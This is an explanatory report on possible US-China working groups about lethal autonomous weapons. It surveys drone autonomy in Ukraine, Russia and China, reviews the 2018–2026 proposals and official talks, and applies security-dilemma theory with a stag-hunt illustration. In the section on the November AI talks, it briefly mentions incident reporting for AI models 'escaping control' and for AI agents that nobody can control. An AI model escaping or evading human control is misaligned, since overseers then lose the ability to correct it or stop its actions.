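# US-China working groups on lethal autonomous weapons: what they could do for arms-race stability

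## What autonomous weapons, arms-race stability and working groups are

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Diplomats call it a lethal autonomous weapons system, or LAWS, and still disagree about what the term covers. The United States, China and Russia all have programmes moving towards such weapons. Security experts in the United States and China have called for guardrails on military AI, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). One proposal is a working group, a standing body of officials and experts that meets regularly on a fixed agenda and reports to its governments. Washington and Beijing agreed to broader talks on AI in 2026 but have not announced a group for autonomous weapons.

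### How an autonomous attack works

A person launches the weapon and sends it towards an area. Its sensors (on a small drone, usually a camera) collect images of what is below. Software classifies the objects in those images, such as a truck, a howitzer or a fuel tank, selects one as the target, and steers the weapon into it. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explained that the onboard computer compares the camera's pictures with examples loaded beforehand, then adjusts the engines or control surfaces so that the drone flies at the match. He added that the computer does not understand the situation as an operator does.

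*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, reduces this sequence to three functions: identifying possible targets, selecting one and engaging it. Governments argue over whether a weapon must perform all three to count as autonomous.

The main reason to automate these steps is jamming. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, which both armies in Ukraine work hard to cut. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises their findings: letting software fly the last stretch raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones could replace eight or nine.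 One company sells a suitable guidance module for $50 to $100. By the report's publication in March 2025, software that recognises targets worked at about a kilometre on average in combat, up from 300 metres.

### Where the person stands

*Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) uses a common shorthand for the human role. A person in the decision loop approves each attack, while a person on the loop watches and may intervene. If people are outside the loop, nobody takes part once the weapon is on its way.

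Most of the AI-assisted drones in Ukraine have kept a person in the loop. An operator picks the target on a screen, and the software takes over only for the final approach. *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) describes a Ukrainian strike in November 2025 in which a person chose the target and the drone finished the attack alone. Under the definition above, this drone was not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. Its hardware, though, may differ very little from that of a drone that selects its own targets.

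The clearest example of supervision is a system that China claims to have. State television has presented a swarm of more than 200 drones under a single operator, who monitors dozens of aircraft on a screen while they swap roles. According to Il Giornale's *200 droni, 1 soldato*, when jamming cuts their communications, the drones switch to an offline mode and keep searching for targets, so the operator can no longer supervise them. In their public account, the Chinese researchers also describe only how the operator monitors the drones, not whether the operator can stop a strike.

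The best-documented case with no human in the loop comes from Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station there, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports the conclusion of a New York Times investigation that operators had directed the drone to that station and an onboard AI system did the final targeting. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* gives more of the evidence. The newspaper's reporters saw two unexploded drones from earlier attacks, each containing an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer that sells for a few hundred dollars. The computer and the lack of remote-control antennas do not prove that AI did the targeting, since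 a drone without antennas might be following a preset route. Stronger evidence came from an unencrypted module, from which Ukrainian specialists recovered terrain images and code. They concluded that its makers had trained it to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks.

Part of the evidence in this case comes from other drones of the same type, because the one that killed people exploded. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings hold, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. A person still chose the petrol station, and the drone selected what to hit once it arrived.

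Much military AI only gives advice. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses neural networks to pick out and classify possible targets in surveillance data. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems use satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage for the same purpose. A person then decides whether to attack, and a separate weapon carries out the attack. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* lists projects of both types in the US military's AI strategy of January 2026. Swarm Forge is for tactics with and against autonomous drone swarms, and Agent Network is for AI agents that help commanders plan and manage battles.

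A diplomatic agreement requiring a person to approve every strike would constrain an autonomous drone but not a system like Lavender, where a person already approves strikes, at least formally. Systems that only advise can also be dangerous. Mishra and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on AI in military decisions risks unintended engagements and unpredictable escalation, which leaves diplomats less time.

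### Two kinds of stability, and proliferation

Arms-race stability is a condition in which neither rival sees a strong reason to build more, or build faster, because of what the other is building. Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a confrontation that has already begun sees an advantage in striking first, or fears that it must. Proliferation is the spread of a weapon, or the means to make it, to more states or armed groups.

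Progress on one of these is not necessarily progress on the others, though people often discuss them as if it were. A Chinese missile test shows the difference. In September 2024 China fired an unarmed intercontinental missile into the Pacific, its first such launch since 1980. Beijing told the United States, France, Britain, Australia and New Zealand beforehand, though not Japan or the Philippines. US officials welcomed the notice as a step towards preventing misperception or miscalculation, according to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). The notice helped crisis stability, because a government that expects a launch is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

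The notice did nothing to slow the arms race. In the same report, Pentagon officials estimated that China's stockpile was in the low 600s of warheads through 2024 and on course to pass 1,000 by 2030. The notice also did not affect whether other countries acquire such missiles. Conversely, a measure can ease an arms race without helping in a crisis. A cap on the number of armed drones might reassure procurement planners without helping two commanders whose drones have just collided.

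### What a working group is, and what it is not

A working group differs from the summit statements, confidence-building measures and treaties it might produce. A summit statement is a text that leaders issue at one meeting. It can commit them to a principle, such as human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which China has affirmed, but it does not assign anyone to work out what the principle requires. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons, such as the 2024 missile notice. A working group could design such a measure, check whether it works and fix it. A treaty legally binds its parties, and a working group need not negotiate one.

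Track II dialogue looks most like an official working group, since experts also meet repeatedly and go through an agenda. But Track II participants speak for themselves, and their governments may use or ignore what they come up with, while members of an official working group have instructions from their governments and report back to people who can act.

The nearest existing model for autonomous weapons is multilateral. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty framework at the United Nations, a Group of Governmental Experts has led the discussion of LAWS since 2017. States gave it a mandate for 2024–26 to formulate, by consensus, the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding in advance whether that instrument would be legally binding. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 the group met for ten days in two sessions and went line by line through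 a "rolling text" that its Dutch chair keeps updating. The group has reached consensus on some principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. Despite years of discussion, it has not settled how to define the weapons or whether they need new rules.

A bilateral group is quicker to convene than a multilateral one and easier to shut down. The United States and China had a consultative mechanism on arms control and nonproliferation until China unilaterally suspended it in April 2024, according to the Department of Defense.

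### What the three powers are building

All three governments talk about autonomy more than they document it. The word can refer to navigation, formation flying or target selection, but only target selection makes a weapon autonomous in the sense used here.

**United States.** The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, set out to accelerate American "military AI dominance" in its AI strategy of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In July it put most of its drone work under one manager, whose portfolio includes underwater and ground vehicles, defences against drones, and software for autonomy and swarming (Department of War, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*). On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command is to have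 powers like those of a military service and to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces.

The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. It needs legislation, and the target date is October 1, 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone operations*. In the meantime, a team named Project Agincourt will bring soldiers, engineers and companies together in short development cycles. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) adds that the team will test systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. Hegseth wants a "high-low mix" of a limited number of sophisticated weapons and masses of cheap autonomous ones. Cancian (2026), in *Reshaping Defense*, cautions that all the initiatives Hegseth announced face a long process.

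It is harder to establish what the United States has already fielded. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a summary of the department's release, includes the department's statement that the Drone Dominance programme has delivered thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. That count would include drones that a pilot flies by remote control from start to finish, so it doesn't show how many of the systems are autonomous.

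The Chinese military calls its goal "intelligentized" warfare. Pentagon analysts quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* describe this as the full integration of AI, big data and advanced computing into the joint force, which China expects to bring the next revolution in military affairs. Swarms are central to the idea. The Hindustan Times' *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, draws on Chinese patents, tenders and research papers. One patent, from April 2024, covers defensive drones that engineers trained to pick out the most vulnerable attacker, as hawks do with prey. In a five-on-five test, the drones destroyed every opponent in 5.3 seconds. The article also describes Swarm 1, a truck that launches up to 48 drones, and the Jiutian, a large "mother ship" drone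 built to release smaller ones.

Patents and television footage show intent and perhaps some engineering, but they are weak evidence of what a unit could do in a war. Pentagon officials who looked at the Chinese systems on display in 2024 found that those advertised as having AI generally still needed people to preprogram fixed targets, pilot them remotely or supply extensive inputs. Other features, such as advanced swarming manoeuvres, were aspirations.

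That assessment is now two years old, and China has shown more since. In March 2026 state television broadcast a full demonstration of the Atlas swarm system, which has a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. In September the state-owned electronics group CETC claimed that Chinese swarms can screen targets autonomously and recover from losses and broken communications, as reported in the Global Times' *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. CETC has a manufacturer's incentive to exaggerate, so its admissions are probably more useful than its claims. It conceded that swarms mixing different types of vehicle remain an unsolved problem, that spotting small targets against a cluttered background needs work, and that parts of the industry put hype ahead of results. *以系统思维推进无人智能作战力量建设* (杜, 张 and 张, 2026), an article in the military's own newspaper on building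 "unmanned intelligent" forces, also lists autonomous coordination within a swarm among the key technologies that China still has to master.

Besides the cheap, mass-produced Molniya, Russian forces have been testing autonomous targeting around Zaporizhzhia on the V2U, a drone that, according to McAuliffe, flies without a link to an operator. Local officials told the New York Times that the targets included petrol stations and propane tanks as well as military sites. The evidence on these drones is physical, and wreckage can show what a drone's makers trained it to find, but not how often the software picks correctly or how many such drones Russia has.

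Ukraine is moving in the same direction. Its Hornet drones fly to a rough target area more than 100 miles away and then use AI to find Russian military vehicles, according to a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes cited in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, May 2026). In March 2025 the CSIS researchers concluded that full autonomy, meaning systems that find, select and attack targets by themselves, did not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield. Either the technology arrived in the next fourteen months or the experts define full autonomy differently. Ukraine first bought AI-equipped drones in quantity in 2024, when it bought about 10,000, compared with the roughly two million drones the country produced that year.

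## The proposals and the official talks so far

Researchers and officials in the United States and China have suggested talks on military AI since at least 2018, but few have called for a US-China group specifically on autonomous weapons. A US government commission came closest in 2021, though it treated such a group as a later step. The two governments held talks on AI in general in 2024 and 2026. China has twice broken off military or arms control talks with the United States, both times over Taiwan.

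### What the proposals ask for

In mid-2018 Xu Nengwu and Ge Hongchang, scholars at China's National University of Defense Technology, published an article on arms control for LAWS in the Chinese journal *Contemporary International Relations*. Lyle Goldstein of the US Naval War College described it in *China's Olive Branch to Save the World from AI Weapons* (The National Interest, 2019). Xu and Ge feared that these weapons would greatly lower the threshold for war. They suggested starting with a small group of specialists in robotics, computer science, law, ethics and defence, who would draw up an agenda and a framework for serious negotiation. Eventually, states would negotiate an "international consultative framework" through the United Nations to control the weapons.

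Xu and Ge explicitly named lethal autonomous weapons but did not want a bilateral group. They saw working through the UN partly as a way to stop a "hegemonic" country, presumably the United States, from writing the rules alone. Both work at a military university, which makes their article more interesting than an ordinary academic paper, but Goldstein cautioned that it was at most a trial balloon, not an official proposal.

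The American proposal of 2021 had more official standing. It came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021), a chapter of the commission's final report, recommended a dialogue in two stages. The State and Defense Departments would raise AI's effect on crisis stability in the existing US-Russia Strategic Security Dialogue, where officials from several departments discussed nuclear weapons and, more recently, new technologies. They would also create an equivalent dialogue with China, attended by military, diplomatic and security officials from both countries. These officials would explain their doctrines for autonomous systems, discuss testing, and say where each side thought a conventional conflict might escalate quickly.

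The second stage is the nearest thing in any of these proposals to a working group on LAWS. Once the general dialogue was running, it might lead to a standing one that dealt only with confidence-building measures for AI-enabled and autonomous weapons. The commission suggested two things that the United States, Russia and China could produce together:

- an "international autonomous incidents agreement", with rules of the road for autonomous military systems, on the model of the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972;
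- "automated escalation tripwires", which engineers would build into weapons so that, in certain scenarios, a conflict could not escalate automatically unless a human intervened.

The commission opposed a global treaty banning autonomous weapons because states had not agreed on a definition, nobody could check compliance, and promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". It also expected Russian and Chinese systems to have gone through less testing than American ones, and wanted US diplomats to use the new channel to explain why that was dangerous. This gives Washington a sensible reason to talk, since a badly tested Chinese weapon could start a fight with American forces, but it makes the dialogue less attractive to Beijing, which would be joining partly to hear about its own shortcomings. The commission said China had resisted such a dialogue for nearly a decade. As evidence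 that this was changing, it cited Chinese experts' active participation in Track II meetings over the previous year.

In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping committed to form a working group on AI but did not define it. The Diplomat's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) republished in part on April 27, 2024, tried to fill in the details, though it gives few about membership. If the delegations had enough people with technical skills, they could write standards for testing AI, but the author thought they were more likely to find ways to share and accept existing standards.

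Most of the blueprint's agenda is civilian: testing, transparency, and a credible way for the two countries to tell each other about safety incidents. On the military side, they would agree on a procedure for drones that lose contact when both navies are in the same area, and each would explain how it keeps humans in charge of nuclear launches. The author expected both delegations to want to air grievances, the Chinese about export controls and the Americans about the use of AI in human rights abuses, and advised them to move on quickly because the group could not settle either issue.

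The blueprint argued that civilian matters should come first because talks without a security element would be more candid and because military AI systems were rare. The second reason is much weaker now, since Ukraine bought thousands of drones with some autonomy in 2024 alone. Talks without a security element may still be more candid, but a group that follows this advice will spend most of its time on something other than weapons.

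### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and the problem of what to govern first

The most recent proposal comes from participants in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have run the dialogue since October 2019. Some participants have held office, including Colin Kahl, who was the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden.

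Two governments cannot regulate every military use of AI at once, so they need a way to decide what comes first. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which includes replies from Kahl and two Chinese participants, Melanie Sisson begins by sorting the ways a crisis could start into two groups. The first is technical failures, which may involve an error that engineers can identify, an error that they cannot, or a signal distorted by something in the natural world. The second is what governments do with AI-enabled systems, which may disrupt or destroy a target deliberately, by accident or through an unauthorised act.

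Sisson then offers three methods of ranking these causes:

- by risk, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the seriousness of its effects;
- by volume, which is the number of foreseeable scenarios in which a given type of system could cause a crisis;
- by maturity, which is how soon a technology will be ready for military use.

The choice of method could change the agenda. Suppose negotiators have to decide whether to first discuss a drone swarm that attacks the wrong ship or an AI system that passes a false warning to nuclear commanders. Ranking by maturity would probably put the swarm first, because armed forces are already testing swarms, while ranking by severity would put the false warning first. Ranking by risk requires a probability, and Sisson concedes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate one. The volume method misses any scenario that nobody foresaw, and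 estimates of maturity need constant updating. Sisson wants the two governments to agree on a method, but she does not choose one or produce her own ranking.

Her Chinese colleagues accept the exercise but doubt that it is enough. Sun Chenghao would combine the methods, starting with technologies close to deployment while watching for immature ones that might advance suddenly. He argues that crises seldom come from a machine's failure alone and more often involve one side misreading the other, so he also wants political agreements, including "red lines" that forbid certain military uses. Sun addresses an arms race more directly than the other participants. To restrain it, he suggests that governments announce deployments in advance, report on operations afterwards and run joint crisis simulations.

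Xiao Qian believes the United States and China are in a security dilemma, where steps one takes to protect itself make the other less secure, and that only rebuilding basic trust offers a way out. Xiao still considers an academic, technically grounded discussion of how to rank risks a constructive place to begin.

Kahl comes closest to writing an agenda for a working group. He proposes a shared classification of failures and incidents, common definitions of dangerous AI-enabled actions, and an exchange of testing principles that would not require either side to hand over code. Each country would tell the other about peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, and afterwards share what it had learned about safety. Both would promise that a human must authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as when one side's aircraft intercept the other's. His list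 has the content that a group on autonomous weapons would need, but he presents it as avenues for Washington and Beijing to explore and does not say which officials should negotiate it.

### Talks started and suspended, 2022–2024

China has called off military talks when the United States angered it over Taiwan. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited the island in August 2022, Beijing cancelled talks between the two countries' theatre commanders, their defence policy talks and their meetings on military safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation in several civilian areas, including climate change and counternarcotics.

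Biden and Xi agreed to resume military contacts when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. According to The Diplomat, they committed only to a future working group on AI, despite rumours of a concrete agreement.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, for the only session of their AI talks under Biden. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about US restrictions on their technology sector, much the same grievances predicted in the blueprint. The two sides issued no joint statement.

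On July 17, two months after the Geneva talks, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it had suspended consultations with Washington on arms control and nonproliferation, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The Pentagon dates the suspension to April, so China may have stopped cooperating before the announcement. The two governments had held only one round of these consultations, in November 2023.

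Neither breakdown had much to do with what the officials were discussing. In 2022 China cancelled talks on preventing accidents at sea while its large exercises around Taiwan were raising the risk of one. Leaders can still agree on a principle while a channel is closed. In November 2024, after the arms control consultations had stopped, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

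### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on the subject (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) observes that the two sides described the summit as a whole very differently, with the White House promoting practical deals and Beijing a doctrine.

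Both governments call that doctrine a "constructive relationship of strategic stability." In nuclear arms control, strategic stability usually refers to weapons and the incentives to use or build them, but in the summit documents it covers the whole relationship. Officials have pursued it through tariffs, investment and drug enforcement, so the phrase's appearance in a communiqué is not in itself a promise to restrain an arms race.

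The September talks were to be the first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They took place during trade negotiations, just before Xi's state visit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York, where US officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026).

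The leaders then approved the SI Dialogue in Washington. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The dialogue's mandate, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". In it, the White House also promised another exchange by November and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes the same dialogue, channel and month.

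The two governments' accounts differ on the name. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". Beijing kept writing "artificial intelligence", and when reporters asked about it, the foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The polite reply commits China to nothing. The disagreement is trivial in itself, but it shows that what one government calls agreed may not be agreed in the other's account.

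Beijing's readout of the meeting included the principle that "AI must be kept under human control", without saying whether it covered military systems. China's list of eight outcomes includes AI as one item. Separately from the eight, it records that the two militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Assigning AI and military crises to different groups of officials could leave autonomous weapons covered by neither.

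The mandate is also modest. Lonergan points out that the dialogue and channel have no enforcement or verification, and would not restrain either country's AI development or shift the balance of AI power between them. She classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and, about sharing with China, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

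### Who runs the SI Dialogue

Economic officials lead the US-China AI dialogue. The September session took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Bessent and He chaired the session, and preparations for the next round went ahead under the same mechanism.

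The Chinese foreign ministry, whose diplomats led the delegation in Geneva, seems to have a smaller role this time. On October 8, a Bloomberg reporter asked its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Neither the commerce ministry's statement nor the United Daily News report mentions a defence official or a Chinese officer. Some may still have attended, but trade negotiators set up the talks and both of the named leaders handle economic policy. The 2021 commission, by contrast, wanted military, diplomatic and security officials from both countries in the dialogue from the beginning.

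The two militaries also meet through other channels, and Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes two such meetings in November 2026. A Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group held its fourth meeting in Washington on November 2 and 3, and officers met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20 under a longstanding agreement on safety at sea and in the air. According to the Chinese accounts, they talked about avoiding miscalculation and reviewed the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. Those accounts do not mention autonomous weapons. The people a group on LAWS would need already meet regularly through these channels, so adding the subject to one of them might be easier than bringing officers into a dialogue run by trade officials.

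The SI Dialogue's topics for November also looked mostly civilian. On the American side, Bessent had mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a speech on November 10, he added testing advanced models before release and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That last phrase is broad enough to cover weapons, though Bessent did not say that it did.

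The fullest Chinese preview of the November AI talks comes from 玉渊谭天, an outlet linked to state media. People involved in the negotiations told the outlet that time had been short in September and that specifics would have to wait until November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists three likely subjects: common grades of AI risk, rules for reporting incidents such as a model escaping control, and a place for more countries in AI governance. The list does not include weapons, but a discussion of what counts as a "major risk" could still help a later military group, which would face similar arguments about definitions.

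### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, and held a three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin the same day. The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip.

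Beijing's published account is much less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout does not mention military decisions. It also presents the sentence as Xi's own view. A few paragraphs earlier, it says both sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so the difference in wording is probably deliberate.

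The White House had not released its own readout when RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) covered the meeting on November 19. The following day, Trump supported part of Bessent's account by telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump as saying separately that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump did not mention weapons in either remark. Frudd's newspaper, The Epoch Times, asked the White House for more about the agreement but had no reply by publication.

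Bessent's own wording is also unsteady. In the same interview he described the understanding in three ways, and each would have a different effect on autonomous weapons:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Read literally, this covers a drone's choice of target, and would rule out autonomous weapons altogether.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". A single drone strike is probably not a major action, so most of the weapons in use or under test would escape the rule.
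- No "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. A commander could meet this condition by ordering an offensive and then leaving thousands of drones to find their own targets.

The last version would permit almost everything that the United States, China and Russia are building. It would also require very little change, since no government is known to be planning to let software start a war. The first version would be a major change of policy for both the United States and China, and it is hard to believe that Washington accepted it seven weeks after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Most likely, the leaders discussed a general principle whose scope nobody has settled.

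Bessent added that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States had to stay ahead in AI. On his account, the understanding covers how the two countries use AI in war but would not limit what they build, so by itself it gives neither side a reason to slow down. Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* notes that Bessent did not say whether the two sides had agreed on a written mechanism or a schedule for further talks on the issue.

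The SI Dialogue was the obvious place for officials to take this further. United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed its next session for 27 November, but it is unclear whether they met that day. The White House's wording, which promised another exchange by November, may also have referred to the summit expected in Shenzhen, as The Korea Times assumed in September. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

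## How talks could slow an arms race, and why either government might refuse

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to nothing in 2026 that limits the autonomous weapons either country may build. Talks could still slow an arms race if each side is building partly because it fears the other, since officials can reduce that fear without negotiating a limit. Talks would do much less to sway a government that builds because it expects to gain an advantage. The US and Chinese governments both show signs of both motives, and each has reasons to distrust the talks.

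### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them worry that others will attack or dominate them. To protect themselves, they acquire more power, which makes the others less secure and drives them to prepare for the worst. Because no group ever feels entirely safe, they all keep acquiring power.

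Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked when states can protect themselves without threatening others. A householder can bar the windows without alarming the neighbours, but a country can seldom protect itself so harmlessly. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, British leaders called it an offensive weapon aimed at them. They often overlooked that the British fleet already threatened Germany's colonies and trade.

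Planners can make the dilemma worse by how they frame a choice. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author worked out what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never considered that neither might. A standing group of US and Chinese officials would at least consider the option of neither side building.

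In a reply to Sisson, Xiao Qian applies Herz's idea to US-China competition in AI and finds all four of its elements:

- no binding treaty or world authority governs the technology;
- the two governments suspect each other's intentions;
- countries are turning to protectionist and security-minded policies;
- the rivalry has left everyone less secure.

In Xiao's account, Washington fears that China's industrial plans threaten US leadership, so it tightens export controls in the name of national security. Beijing sees those controls as an attempt to contain China and deny it technological progress.

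Xiao's examples mostly concern chips, investment and alliances rather than weapons. Xiao describes the American measures in detail but mentions China's military rise only as something that started a debate in Washington. An American author could write the same essay with the roles reversed, which tends to support Xiao's diagnosis.

Whether the security dilemma applies to autonomous weapons depends on what they can do. According to Jervis, it almost disappears when countries can buy arms that only defend, such as forts and fixed guns. Mobile weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Most autonomous drones are also ambiguous, since a swarm that can attack a landing fleet could also protect one. Short-range drones are less threatening because they cannot reach far into the other side's territory.

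Jervis also expected states to have some warning of an attack, because offensive weapons usually take time to build and are hard to hide. This is less reassuring when an army can gain a new capability by installing software on drones it already owns.

### From better information to restraint

In a working group, officials from each side could explain what their autonomous weapons are for, how they test them and when a person must approve an attack. Planners on the other side would then have less reason to assume the worst. Their government might feel less need to match every new system, and could finish testing its own weapons before giving them to troops.

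Information does not always reassure the other side, though. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines. The Americans meant to show restraint, but the Chinese team thought the carrier was now less vulnerable to attack and in an ideal position to start combat operations. Regular meetings might have taught the Americans how China would interpret the move. But participants this suspicious of the other side could also misinterpret what they heard in a briefing.

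Chinese television's swarm footage can lead to worst-case planning, because an American planner who can't tell whether one soldier really controls 200 drones has to allow for the possibility. A frank Chinese account of the system's limits could lower American estimates, as the Pentagon's examination of Chinese equipment did in 2024, but it could also raise them if the swarm works well. Beijing may even prefer that Americans overestimate the swarm.

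The last step, in which less pressure leads to more careful testing, matters most for safety. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* quotes the researcher Christian Ruhl, who warns that testing "may fall by the wayside as competition heats up". This is a prediction about incentives rather than a finding, but the danger is easy to see. Machine-learning systems break easily even in ideal conditions, according to Foreign Policy's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022), and some shipboard defences that might be involved in a naval confrontation can act without a human decision. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) also lists the limits of machine learning among the ways military AI could cause inadvertent conflict.

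Meetings might also help by showing each delegation how its own weapons look to the other. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the treaty. Officials who think like this treat every foreign objection as proof of hostile intent. Jervis also warns of the opposite error. British leaders in the 1930s were so alert to the security dilemma that they treated Hitler as an insecure neighbour with limited grievances.

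### A worked illustration

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to restrain their autonomous weapons programmes or race ahead. The numbers here, invented to illustrate the logic, represent what one government gets from each outcome. The other government faces the same choice.

| | Other side restrains | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | T | 2 |

Suppose each government's payoff is 3 if both restrain, 2 if both race, 0 if it restrains alone, and T if it races alone. If T is 2.5, a government prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, so its only reason to race is the fear of restraining alone. Let q be the probability that its rival restrains. The expected payoff is 3q from restraint and 2.5q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 0.5q, from racing. Restraint is at least as good when 3q ≥ 2 + 0.5q, so q must be at least 0.8. A government that is 70% sure its rival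 will restrain will race, even though both would be better off if neither did. If talks raise its confidence to 85%, it will restrain, even without inspections.

This is a version of what Jervis calls the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag if they all cooperate but may chase a rabbit if they doubt one another.

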